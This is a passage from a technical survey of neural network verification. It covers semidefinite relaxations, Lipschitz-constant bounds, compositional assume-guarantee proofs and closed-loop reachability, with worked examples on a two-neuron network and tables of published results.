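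### DeepSDP and proofs by multipliers

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas developed a closely related method, DeepSDP, in 2019. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) describes it as the dual of a relaxation like the one above. DeepSDP searches for non-negative multipliers, one for each quadratic condition, that combine the conditions into a proof of the bound.

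For the two-neuron network, let a1 = h1 − z1/2 and a2 = h2 − z2/2. Since h1² = h1·z1 and h2² = h2·z2, some algebra gives

1 + √2 − y = 0.5·(x1 − 1)² + 0.707·[(a1 − 0.707)² + (a2 − 0.707)²] + 0.854·(1 − x1²) + 0.354·(1 − x2²)

with the decimals rounded. Squares are never negative, and neither are 1 − x1² and 1 − x2² on the square of inputs. The right-hand side is therefore at least 0, which proves y ≤ 1 + √2. Anyone can check this identity without trusting the solver that found the multipliers.

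DeepSDP also includes a condition for each pair of neurons. The slope of a ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so when z1 and z2 differ, h1 and h2 differ in the same direction and by no more. As a quadratic inequality, this is

(h1 − h2)·(h1 − h2 − (z1 − z2)) ≤ 0

The solution with value 2.414 already satisfies it, so it does not help here. The number of these conditions grows with the square of the number of neurons.

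### Results on networks trained for other methods

Raghunathan and colleagues tested their relaxation on three networks that classify MNIST digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two networks had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and had been trained in a way that made them easier to verify with some other method. The third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was trained adversarially. The table gives percentages of 1,000 test images.

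| Training | Misclassified under PGD attack | Not proved by semidefinite relaxation | Not proved by triangle linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a bound on the network's gradient | 15 | 20 | 97 |
| On a linear relaxation | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| On inputs found by PGD | 9 | 18 | 100 |

The linear program works well only on the network trained for it, whereas the semidefinite relaxation works on all three. The last row exaggerates the difference because the linear program had to use loose interval bounds for neurons in the deeper layers. But the semidefinite relaxation used the same bounds and still proved 82% of the images robust. Without any bounds on the intermediate neurons, it failed on more than 90% of images.

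It is unclear how many of the remaining images are robust, because a stronger attack might have succeeded on some of them. After an attack, the correct label's score exceeded the highest wrong label's by an average of only 1.2 for these images, compared with 4.5 for the images that the relaxation had proved robust.

On the first network in the table, Tjeng and Tedrake's exact method, which uses mixed-integer programming, left 30% of images unproved, against 20% for the relaxation. But it could handle convolutional versions of the other two networks, which were too large for the semidefinite solvers of the time, and left only 4.4% and 7.2% of images unproved.

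### When the relaxation is exact

The bound is exact if every vector in the best solution points along E or directly against it, because each then amounts to an ordinary number. Azuma and colleagues proved that this happens for a single neuron if the midpoint of its input range is not negative. If the midpoint is negative, the bound may not be exact. For example, if z runs from −5 to 1, the true maximum of h is 1 but the relaxation gives 1.125. The triangle relaxation is exact in this case, so the semidefinite relaxation isn't always tighter for a single neuron.

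They extended the result to a layer in which every neuron has its own input and the input set is a box. Such a layer is just a collection of separate neurons. Both neurons in the two-neuron network have a midpoint of 0, but they share their inputs, so the theorem does not apply and the bound is not exact.

Azuma and colleagues also state, incorrectly, that the relaxation is always exact for one hidden layer if the input set is a ball. A counterexample is a network with six neurons, ReLU(w·x) and ReLU(−w·x) for each of three unit vectors w in the plane at 120° to one another. The output is the sum of the neurons, and x ranges over the disc of radius 1. The true maximum is 2. In the relaxation, X1 and X2 can be perpendicular to E and to each other, each with length 1/√2. Every Z then has length 1/√2, every neuron can reach 1/(2√2), and the six add up to 2.12. The proof fails because it holds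 certain multipliers fixed while changing the solution they depend on.

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, instead studied how far an input must move before the network's output lies within a distance ρ of a chosen target. For a single neuron, he found exactly when the relaxation gives the correct distance. If the input starts at −1 and the target output is 1, the relaxation is exact when ρ is below 0.5 or at least 1, and gives too low a value in between. With ρ = 0.8, the output must reach 0.2, so the input must move by at least 1.2, but the relaxation proves only 1.04.

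For one hidden layer without biases, Zhang gives two sufficient conditions. The relaxation is exact if the starting input already meets the target, so that no change is needed. It is also exact if the target is reachable with some room to spare and the start is not too far from it. Let t be the smallest entry of the target and let κ be a number computed from the weight matrix W:

- ρ < t / (2(1 + κ))
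- no entry of W times the starting input differs from the target by t² / (2ρκ) or more

The definition of κ requires W·Wᵀ to be invertible, which rules out layers with more neurons than inputs. For the two-neuron network, κ = 1. If the target is h1 = h2 = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the relaxation is exact whenever z1 and z2 both start within 2.5 of 1.

These theorems do not apply to the usual robustness problem of finding the smallest change that makes a wrong label score higher. Zhang shows that this problem is a limiting case in which ρ goes to infinity and the target moves away with it. In this limit, the relaxation is generally loose, even with one layer.

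### Why depth loosens the bound

Zhang solved 1,000 instances of his version of the problem on a convolutional MNIST network. The relaxation was exact in every one-layer instance, at least for intermediate values of ρ, but in no instance with two or more layers.

His explanation is geometric. With one layer, the output vector H must lie in a ball around the target, and the shortest such vector points along E. With two layers, only the second layer's output must lie in the ball. The first layer's output must lie beyond a hyperbola-shaped surface, and on this surface it can point far away from E without becoming much longer.

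The two-neuron network shows the effect if we apply the ReLU a second time to h1 and h2. This changes nothing in the real network, because h1 and h2 are never negative. In the relaxation, however, the best H1 has a component of 1.207 along E and a total length of 1.307. The formula for the sphere then lets the second ReLU output

(1.207 + 1.307)/2 = 1.257

Adding a redundant layer raises the bound on y to at least 2.51, so the relaxation can no longer prove y ≤ 2.5. A well-designed verifier would detect that the second layer's inputs are never negative and remove the layer. But the bounds loosen in the same way in ordinary deep networks, where the layers cannot be removed.

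### Cuts that close part of the gap

Researchers have added several kinds of inequality to the basic relaxation. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. The first is the top edge of the triangle, which tightens the relaxation in cases such as the neuron with inputs from −5 to 1. It does not help with the two-neuron network, because the semidefinite relaxation already keeps each hidden unit well below that edge.

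The second comes from multiplying two known inequalities. In the two-neuron network, 1 + x2 ≥ 0 and h1 − z1 ≥ 0, so

(1 + x2)·(h1 − z1) ≥ 0

Multiplying this out gives a linear condition on the entries of P. The solution with value 2.414 violates this condition because it makes the product −0.29. The same is true of (1 − x2)·(h2 − z2) ≥ 0. Adding both conditions lowers the bound to √10 − 1, or about 2.16, which proves y ≤ 2.2 without splitting into cases.

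Choosing which products to include is difficult because their number also grows with the square of the number of neurons. Boyer and colleagues use a heuristic to select a percentage of them.

*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea by writing every variable as a difference of non-negative quantities and requiring all entries of P to be non-negative. The result, called a doubly non-negative relaxation, is the first step in a hierarchy that approaches an exact formulation found by Brown and colleagues in 2022. In the exact formulation, P must be the product of a matrix without negative entries and its transpose. Checking whether a given matrix has this form is itself NP-hard, so the exact formulation does not remove the hardness of verification.

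On 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, Zhang and colleagues matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. In further tests with more neurons or layers, the relaxation itself was exact in all but two instances. These networks were tiny and untrained, and it is still unknown whether the relaxation is often exact for large trained ones.

*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) concerns a higher level of the same kind of hierarchy, which also includes products of more than two variables. Its exactness result applies to one-layer networks with restrictions on which neurons may share inputs.

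### The cost of the matrix

The matrix P has a row and a column for every input and every hidden neuron. For a network with 65,000 neurons, it has more than 4 billion entries, which take up about 34 gigabytes in double precision. With interior-point methods, the standard solvers, the time per step grows with the cube of the number of rows, so doubling the size of the network makes each step take about eight times as long.

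Raghunathan and colleagues' semidefinite relaxation took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, while the linear program took 5 minutes. Their matrices had between 1,100 and 1,300 rows. If running time grows with the cube of the matrix size, the same computer would take several years per image for a network with 65,000 neurons, even if it had enough memory.

A solver can save time by dividing the matrix. In a feedforward network, the ReLU conditions connect only neighbouring layers, so the solver can use a smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers and require the matrices to agree where they overlap. For ten layers of 100 neurons, this replaces one matrix of about 1,000 rows with nine of about 200. Because computation grows with the cube of the matrix size, this reduces it by a factor of roughly 14. Boyer and colleagues divide the matrix this way, remove the stable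 neurons from it, and solve one problem per image instead of one for every wrong label. For a classifier with 1,000 labels, the last change replaces 999 semidefinite programs with one somewhat larger program.

Other researchers have changed the solver. *Enabling Certification of Verification-Agnostic Networks via Memory-Efficient Semidefinite Programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) uses a first-order method, which improves the multipliers in small gradient steps and never stores the full matrix. Any valid set of multipliers proves a bound, as in the DeepSDP example, so the solver can stop early and still give a sound answer. This was a large advance, but *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the best semidefinite solvers with hardware acceleration remain impractical above about 10,000 neurons.

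A third approach, Burer–Monteiro factorisation, replaces P with V·Vᵀ, where V has only a few columns. With two columns, 65,000 neurons need 130,000 numbers instead of 4 billion. But the new problem is not convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum. That optimum can lie below the relaxation's maximum, so it can't serve as an upper bound on y until a separate calculation confirms that it is global.

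Zhang and colleagues use this factorisation with two columns. Requiring all entries to be non-negative makes it harder to confirm that a solution is optimal, because many sets of multipliers fit the same solution and only some prove its optimality. Their procedure searches for a suitable set, but in their tests the search was a semidefinite program as large as the original. They leave a faster search to future work. Without the factorisation, their interior-point solver ran out of memory on a toy network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons.

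### SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN adds one inequality from the semidefinite relaxation to bound propagation, so no solver has to handle the large matrix. Chiu and colleagues designed it for input sets that are balls, which limit the Euclidean length of the change to the input (the square root of the sum of the squared changes).

Ordinary bound propagation handles balls badly because it derives its lines from a separate range for each neuron, as if the set were a box. The smallest box around a ball of radius ρ in n dimensions has corners √n·ρ from the centre. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, the corners are about 55 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface is.

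Suppose that the inputs of the two-neuron network range over the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1 instead of the square. The true maximum of y is still 2, at (1, 0). Each of z1 and z2 runs from −√2 to √2, so bound propagation uses h1 ≤ (z1 + √2)/2 and the same line for h2. Adding them gives

y ≤ x1 + √2 ≤ 2.41

But z1 and z2 cannot both be √2, since the pair (z1, z2) lies in a disc of radius √2. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the lines and recalculates the constant for the whole layer. Its formula contains one new parameter, λ, and for this network the constant is

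λ + 1/(4λ)

Every positive λ gives a valid bound. The best choice, λ = 1/2, lowers the constant from √2 to 1, so y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, which is exact. For the original square, (z1, z2) lies in a disc of radius 2, and the best constant is √2. The bound is then 1 + √2, the same as the full semidefinite relaxation gives.

In a larger network, the verifier adjusts one λ per layer by gradient steps, along with the existing slopes α. A full semidefinite relaxation would add about n² variables for a layer of n neurons. Chiu and colleagues prove that the new constant can be up to √n times smaller than the old one, as it is here with n = 2. Their proof covers only a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero. The evidence for deeper networks and other centres is experimental.

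SDP-CROWN was tested on 200 images per network. The table gives verified accuracy in percent and the average time per image. The PGD column gives accuracy under the PGD attack, which is an upper limit on verified accuracy. The branch-and-bound column gives the best result among three methods that add case splits or cutting planes to bound propagation.

| Network and Euclidean limit | PGD limit | SDP-CROWN | Branch and bound | α-CROWN |
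|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small fully connected, 1.0 | 54 | 32.5 (2.5 s) | 41 (173 s) | 1.5 (1.2 s) |
| MNIST, large convolutional, 0.3 | 84 | 79.5 (88 s) | 0 (about 300 s) | 0 (66 s) |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, 24/255 | 52.5 | 43.5 (9 s) | 18 (about 220 s) | 6 (4.4 s) |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 8/255 | 72.5 | 63.5 (73 s) | 6 (about 280 s) | 2.5 (47 s) |

The last network has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. A full semidefinite relaxation was feasible only for the first network, where it verified 53% of images, almost the PGD limit, in 0.3 hours per image. On the same network, SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds per image but verified 20 percentage points fewer, and branch and bound also did better than SDP-CROWN. SDP-CROWN's one parameter per layer therefore gives only part of the benefit of the full matrix, but it still makes a very large difference on the large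 networks, where the full matrix is infeasible.

The networks tested favour this result. Chiu and colleagues retrained all of them to have a small upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. They did this because the methods would otherwise have had little robustness to verify. On the convolutional networks, even simple Lipschitz bounds did better than α-CROWN. The experiments do not show how much SDP-CROWN would help on ordinarily trained networks.

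The limits in the table are Euclidean, so they also allow much smaller changes than similar numbers in earlier sections. A Euclidean limit of 8/255 lets one colour value change by 8/255, or all 3,072 values change by about 0.14/255 each. The CIFAR-10 networks from certified training had to withstand changes of 2/255 or 8/255 in every value at once. For box-shaped sets like those, the relaxation of each neuron already starts from a suitable range, so SDP-CROWN loses its main advantage.

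## Compositional bounds: proving the parts and combining the proofs

The matrix in a semidefinite relaxation is large because it relates every neuron to every other. A compositional method instead cuts the system into parts, bounds each part alone and passes only a summary of the result to the next. No single calculation has to cover the whole system, but the method can't recover any correlation that the summary omits. Interval bounds work this way, passing on only one range per neuron. Reachability analysis of a closed loop can lose correlations in the same way from one time step to the next.

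### Multiplying the norms of the layers

An even smaller summary of each layer is a single number, its Lipschitz constant. For the linear part of a layer, this is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. A ReLU never moves two values further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

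In the two-neuron network, the first layer turns (x1, x2) into (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), which lengthens every vector by √2. The output weights (1, 1) also have norm √2, so the product is 2. Every point of the square lies within √2 of the centre, where y = 0, which gives

y ≤ 0 + 2·√2 ≈ 2.83

This is tighter than the interval bound of 4 and the triangle bound of 3, but it proves neither y ≤ 2.5 nor y ≤ 2.2.

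The product equals the true Lipschitz constant, which is 2 because y = 2·x1 in the right-hand triangle. The bound is loose because the constant gives the steepest slope but not its direction. The output rises at a rate of 2 only towards the right, where the edge of the square is 1 away from the centre. The corners are √2 away, but towards the two right-hand corners the output rises at a rate of only √2. If the inputs ranged over the disc of radius 1 instead, the same calculation would give y ≤ 2, the exact maximum.

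In other networks, the product can be far above the true constant. Consider

- h1 = ReLU(10·x1) and h2 = ReLU(0.1·x2)
- y = 0.1·h1 + 10·h2

Both layers have a norm of about 10, so the product of the norms is about 100. But the layers' scaling factors cancel, leaving y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), whose Lipschitz constant is √2. The product is about 70 times too large because the first layer's norm measures the most it can stretch a vector but doesn't show that it stretches only h1, which the second layer then shrinks.

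### LipSDP and its faster relatives

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, call the product bound scalable but trivial. Their alternative, LipSDP, is a semidefinite program that compares two runs of the network on different inputs. Let Δz be the difference between the two inputs to a ReLU and Δh the difference between its two outputs. The slope of a ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so

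Δh·(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0

LipSDP uses one non-negative multiplier per neuron to combine these inequalities into a proof that the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. It chooses the multipliers that make L as small as possible. In the example with weights of 10 and 0.1, the multipliers compensate for the different scales of the two neurons, and L is exactly √2. LipSDP-Layer, a version that takes less computation, uses one multiplier for a whole layer, and its best bound on the example is about 50.5.

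Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a tighter version with extra multipliers for pairs of neurons, and reported that its bounds almost matched a lower estimate of the true constant. This version is unsound because it assumes that if one neuron's input rises by more than another's, its output rises by at least as much. But when a neuron's input rises from −1 to 0, its output stays at 0, while a neuron whose input rises from 0 to 0.5 has its output rise by 0.5. (This objection does not apply to DeepSDP, whose condition on pairs compares two neurons on the same input.) Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, cite a published counterexample and add that the error also affects the method of Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, which replaces LipSDP's large constraint with an equivalent collection of smaller ones.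 Only one setting of that method's sparsity parameter remains valid.

LipSDP's computation grows as n⁴m⁴ for a network with n hidden layers of m neurons each. The usual remedy is to split the network into subnetworks, solve each one separately and multiply the resulting Lipschitz constants, but this reintroduces the looseness of product bounds wherever the network is split.

ECLipsE passes a matrix from each layer to the next. The matrix describes how much the network so far can stretch its input in each direction, whereas the product keeps only the largest stretch. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that LipSDP's condition on one large matrix is equivalent to a series of conditions on matrices the size of a single layer. At each layer, the algorithm uses the previous matrix to choose the current layer's multipliers and compute the next matrix. It still loses some accuracy because it looks only one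 layer ahead when it chooses the multipliers. The computation grows as nm⁴. A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, calculates one multiplier per layer from a formula, which reduces the growth to nm³. On the small example, ECLipsE gives √2 and ECLipsE-Fast gives 70.7.

Xu and Sivaranjani tested these methods on randomly generated networks. With 80 neurons per layer and a limit of 15 minutes, LipSDP failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50, while the running time of both new algorithms, ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast, grew linearly with depth. ECLipsE scaled less well with width. On networks with 50 layers, it exceeded a 30-minute limit once the layers had 300 neurons, whereas ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds with 1,000 neurons per layer.

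A Lipschitz constant can also be local, covering only a region of inputs. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) allows a separate slope range for every neuron, so a neuron that is inactive throughout the region can have slope 0. In the two-neuron network, suppose x1 lies within 0.1 of 0 and x2 within 0.1 of 0.8. Neuron 1 is then active, neuron 2 is inactive, and the constant falls from 2 to √2. Over the full square, both neurons are unstable and the constant stays at 2.

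### Lipschitz bounds on trained classifiers

To verify an image with a Lipschitz constant, the verifier subtracts another label's score from the correct label's score. It then multiplies the Lipschitz constant of that difference by the allowed change and subtracts the product from the difference. If the result is positive for every other label, the image is robust. Chiu and colleagues used this method as a baseline for SDP-CROWN. The table gives verified accuracy in percent for some of their networks, with the total time to compute the constant. This time is per network, whereas the times in the previous section are per image.

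| Network and Euclidean limit | PGD limit | Product of norms | LipSDP in two-layer pieces | LipSDP on whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small fully connected, 1.0 | 54 | 29 (0.02 s) | 29.5 (19 s) | 30.5 (62 s) |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.3 | 84.5 | 77.5 (0.1 s) | 78 (875 s) | 78.5 (0.9 h) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C, 24/255 | 47 | 36.5 (0.2 s) | 37 (0.5 h) | 38.5 (1 h) |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 8/255 | 72.5 | 47.5 (1.2 s) | not feasible | not feasible |

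On the small convolutional MNIST network, LipSDP needed about 30,000 times as long as the product to verify one percentage point more.

The gap is probably this small because Chiu and colleagues had retrained the networks for small Lipschitz bounds, which removes the kind of looseness that LipSDP corrects. In the example with weights of 10 and 0.1, replacing all four weights with 1 leaves the function unchanged but reduces the product from 100 to √2. Training that penalises the bound pushes the weights in this direction. On ordinarily trained networks the gap could be much larger, but the product would then usually be too loose to verify anything.

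Even an exact global Lipschitz constant would fail to verify some robust images, because it applies the network's steepest slope to every image. SDP-CROWN, which bounds each image separately, verified 81.5% on the same network. For very large networks, though, the product may be the only Lipschitz bound available. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as still much less scalable, despite the recent decompositions.

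### Assume-guarantee contracts

A Lipschitz constant describes only how sensitive a part is. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which software engineers have used for decades, allows any condition to serve as the summary. Suppose a system consists of two parts in sequence, with an input set A and a set G of acceptable outputs. The verifier chooses an intermediate condition I and proves two statements:

1. If the input lies in A, the output of the first part satisfies I.
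2. If the input to the second part satisfies I, its output lies in G.

Suppose one proof shows that the first part of a system maps every input in A to a value that satisfies condition I, and a second proof shows that the next part maps every such value to an output in G. Together, the proofs show that every input in A leads to an output in G. Condition I is a guarantee of the first part and an assumption of the second. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed this approach for systems that combine networks with ordinary software, and identified choosing suitable conditions as the main challenge.

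The two-neuron network shows why. Let the first part compute h1 and h2, let the second part add them to get y, and let the property be y ≤ 2.5. The condition "h1 and h2 are both at most 1.25" would prove the property, but it is false, since h1 = 2 at (1, 1). Each neuron reaches 2, so the tightest true separate limits are h1 ≤ 2 and h2 ≤ 2, which are too weak because they allow y = 4. A condition on both neurons together, h1 + h2 ≤ 2, would work, but for this network proving it is as hard as the original problem.

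### Cutting large networks into pieces

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a tool that applies this rule to the layers of a single network, mainly to reduce memory use. On a graphics card with 24 GB, both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT ran out of memory on image classifiers with more than nine residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them). CoVeNN runs one of these verifiers on each piece of the network in turn, so only one piece has to fit in memory at a time.

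The intermediate conditions are ranges for the neurons at each cut. In their worked example, the inputs satisfy −2 ≤ x1 ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, the property is y1 > y2, and two neurons, n1 and n2, connect the two pieces. CoVeNN considers four conditions:

| Condition | Origin | First piece | Second piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|n1\| ≤ 5, \|n2\| ≤ 10 | bound propagation | proved | not proved |
| \|n1\| ≤ 2, \|n2\| ≤ 4 | extremes found by sampling | false | would suffice |
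| \|n1\| ≤ 3, \|n2\| ≤ 5 | between the two above | not proved | would suffice |
| \|n1\| ≤ 4, \|n2\| ≤ 7 | loosened after the failed proof | proved | proved |

In the last step, when the verifier cannot prove n1 ≤ 3, it returns the best bound it did prove, here n1 ≤ 4, which becomes the new condition. In a large network, CoVeNN tightens the bounds only on the neurons with the widest ranges and repeats the process for up to four rounds.

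The tests covered seven networks, with 20 robustness properties each and a limit of one hour per property. Three of the networks were autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it, and four were residual classifiers. The table gives the number of properties proved with NeuralSAT as the underlying verifier.

| Network | Layers | Neurons | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN without refinement | CoVeNN |
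|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 43,000 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Classifier, 6 blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Classifier, 12 blocks | 38 | 627,000 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Classifier, 18 blocks | 56 | 700,000 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Classifier, 36 blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total (of 140) | | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

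α,β-CROWN alone proved 11 of the 140 properties, and CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN inside proved 59. Duong and colleagues attribute the shortfall against NeuralSAT partly to α,β-CROWN's weaker support for a type of layer that the autoencoders use.

These results are impressive for networks this deep, but the improvement comes from using less memory rather than from tighter bounds. On the six-block classifier, which fits entirely in memory, CoVeNN proved no more properties than NeuralSAT. A larger graphics card would presumably let the ordinary verifiers prove some of the other properties too.

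Ranges also omit every relation between the neurons at a cut. If CoVeNN cut the two-neuron network after its hidden layer, refinement could not prove y ≤ 2.5, because the ranges from 0 to 2 are already as tight as possible. CoVeNN reduces such losses by preferring cuts that few values cross and by making as few cuts as memory allows, and even the 110-layer network needed only three pieces.

CoVeNN can return only "proved" or "unknown". A violation found in a later piece doesn't refute the property, because the intermediate values that cause it may never occur. A proof is only as reliable as the verifier used on each piece. CoVeNN's tests contained no property known to be false, so they were unlikely to expose false proofs like those NeuralSAT gave on SoundnessBench.

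### Joining network verifiers to proof assistants

A contract can also separate a network from the system around it. Daggitt and colleagues state the rule as follows. Let Φ be the safety property of the whole system and ψ a condition on the network alone. The proof then consists of two statements:

- The actual network satisfies ψ.
- For every function f that satisfies ψ, the system with f as its controller satisfies Φ.

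A network verifier proves the first statement. The second concerns equations of motion and unlimited time, and a person proves it in a proof assistant such as Rocq.

For the car in a crosswind, ψ requires the network's output to be within 1.25 of b − 2a whenever the current reading a and the previous reading b both lie within ±3.25. Substituting this into the equations of motion makes the position and speed cancel, which leaves

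next position = (previous sensor error) − 2·(current sensor error) + (wind shift) + δ

where δ is the network's deviation from b − 2a. The four terms are at most 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1.25 in size, and δ is strictly below its limit, so the car is always less than 3 units from the centre. The next reading is then within 3.25, so ψ applies again at the next step, and at every step after that.

The choice of 1.25 matters. A limit of 1.5 would allow a reading to reach 3.5, which is outside the range that ψ covers, so the argument would fail. The argument would still work with a limit close to 0, but a trained network would be unlikely to satisfy ψ.

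Daggitt and colleagues carried out this proof in the proof assistants Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. They connected each to the verifier Marabou through Vehicle, a language in which the user writes ψ once. Vehicle translates ψ into queries for Marabou and into a statement for the proof assistant. Earlier work by Samuel Teuber and colleagues had also combined a network verifier with a proof assistant, but joined the two results by hand.

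The network stays outside the proof assistant. Daggitt and colleagues argue that putting it inside is impractical because a trained network may have millions of parameters and PyTorch has about 3,500 operators. Previous attempts supported only three operators and still had trouble with scale.

A similar approach is to look for an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2024) uses such invariants to prove safety over unlimited time. In the car example, the invariant limits positions to within 3 and readings to within 3.25.

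### The antibiotic controller

Vancomycert, the dosing system from the SMT section, applies the same rule to a medical device. Its network has five inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and about 9,000 parameters. Sirman and colleagues require that the current concentration plus the peak caused by the new dose never exceeds the toxic limit. Their Rocq proof then covers one dose at a time. They assume that doses are far enough apart for the previous one to have peaked, so the concentration from earlier doses can only fall after a new one.

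The contract covers adults aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg and whose temperature and white blood cell count fall within set ranges. The Rocq proof holds for any valid absorption rate, elimination rate and blood volume, but Marabou needs specific values for these, so it has to check the network again for each set.

Sirman and colleagues trained the network on simulated patients but did not evaluate how well it treats them, because they aimed to demonstrate the method. A controller that gave almost no drug would pass the same safety check. The proof also applies to a real patient only to the extent that the model describes that patient accurately. The model treats the body as a single compartment and the drug as an oral dose, whereas hospitals normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections.

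The two halves of the proof also combine less exactly than the rule suggests. Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities, so Sirman and colleagues split the property in two. Up to 99% of the toxic limit, the predicted peak must stay below the limit. Above 99%, the dose must be smaller than a tiny number ε, and they count any such dose as zero. But a small offset they added makes every output positive, so the guarantee near the limit depends on the device withholding these doses.

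### What the combined proof relies on

Rocq checks every step of the argument about the system, but it takes Marabou's result as an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof. An error in Marabou could make the theorem false without Rocq detecting it. The user also has to trust that Vehicle gives ψ the same meaning in Marabou's queries as in the proof assistant. Daggitt and colleagues consider a mismatch unlikely because Vehicle's language is small. For Agda and Rocq, Vehicle stores a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the verified network file so that nobody can replace the network unnoticed.

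Certificates like Marabou's would remove the need to trust the verifier, and Sirman and colleagues hope to have Vehicle pass them to the proof assistant. However, Elboher, Isac and colleagues point out in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* that existing verifiers that produce certificates do not support abstraction, which modern tools increasingly rely on for large networks. They propose a compositional approach, in which one proof establishes that a simplified network satisfies the property and another that the simplified network covers the behaviour of the original.

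## Reachability analysis of closed loops

Reachability analysis doesn't need a hand-derived condition on the network, unlike the safety proofs for the car in a crosswind and the antibiotic device. A tool starts with a set of initial states and computes a set that contains every state reachable one control period later. It then repeats the calculation from that new set until the end of the time horizon. Each computed set is usually larger than the true reachable set, so errors from early periods carry over to all the later ones.

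### One control period

Digital controllers usually work by sample and hold. The controller reads the state, the network computes a command, and the actuator holds this command constant until the next reading. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) handles each period as follows, and most other tools do something similar:

1. Bound the network's output over the current set of states, using a verifier such as CROWN.
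2. Enclose the motion of the plant, which is the control engineer's term for the physical system. The tool adds the command to the state as an extra variable that stays constant during the period, then encloses every solution of the equations of motion.
3. Use the set of states at the end of the period as the starting set for the next one.

Suppose a cart has a position between 0.9 and 1.1 and a velocity between −0.1 and 0.1, and for these states the network commands an acceleration between −1.2 and −0.8. After a 0.1-second period, the velocity lies between −0.22 and 0.02 and the position between 0.884 and 1.106. The tool also has to enclose the positions during the period, because the cart could pass through a thin obstacle between two readings.

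### What each kind of set keeps

The way a tool represents a set of states determines how much information it keeps about the dependencies between variables. For the two-neuron network, the true range of the output y is 0 to 2, and the table shows the range that can be proved with each representation.

| Representation | What it keeps | Range of y |
|---|---|---|
| Box | a separate range for each variable | 0 to 4 |
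| Zonotope | linear dependence on shared factors | −1 to 3 |
| Polynomial zonotope | products and powers of shared factors | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| Taylor model | a polynomial in the initial state and time, plus an error interval | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| Star set | linear dependence, plus linear constraints on the factors | 0 to 3 |
| Star sets, split at unstable neurons | the same for each piece | 0 to 2 |

A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of vectors called generators. Each generator has a factor that can take any value from −1 to 1, and every choice of factors gives one point of the set. The square of inputs is a zonotope whose factors are x1 and x2. A linear layer transforms a zonotope exactly, and an unstable ReLU adds a new factor e for the error:

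h1 = z1/2 + 1/2 + e1/2

With the same formula for h2, the sum is y = x1 + 1 + (e1 + e2)/2. The variable x2 cancels because the formulas for both neurons contain the same factor, a dependence that a box would not have kept.

A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the factors. The points (a, a²) with a between −1 and 1 form a curved arc, for example, which no ordinary zonotope can represent because zonotopes are convex. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) introduced them to network verification on the grounds that the set of outputs of a network often has a complex shape, which makes convex enclosures too conservative. For z between −2 and 2, the ReLU lies between z/2 + z²/4 and the same expression plus 1/4. Adding the two neurons gives

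y = x1 + (x1² + x2²)/2 + (an error between 0 and 0.5)

This is at most 2.5, which is just enough to prove the first of the two properties.

A Taylor model could hold the same polynomial with the same error interval. Tools use Taylor models mainly for the plant, because a polynomial in the initial state and time is a natural way to describe the solutions of a differential equation.

Star sets also have a centre and generators, but any linear constraints can be placed on their factors. A tool can therefore cut a star along the line z1 = 0 to get two smaller stars. Cutting at both neurons gives the four triangles and the exact range. But the number of stars can double with each unstable neuron, and finding a star's range requires solving a linear program. Without cuts, the tool uses the constraints of the triangle relaxation.

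### How errors compound

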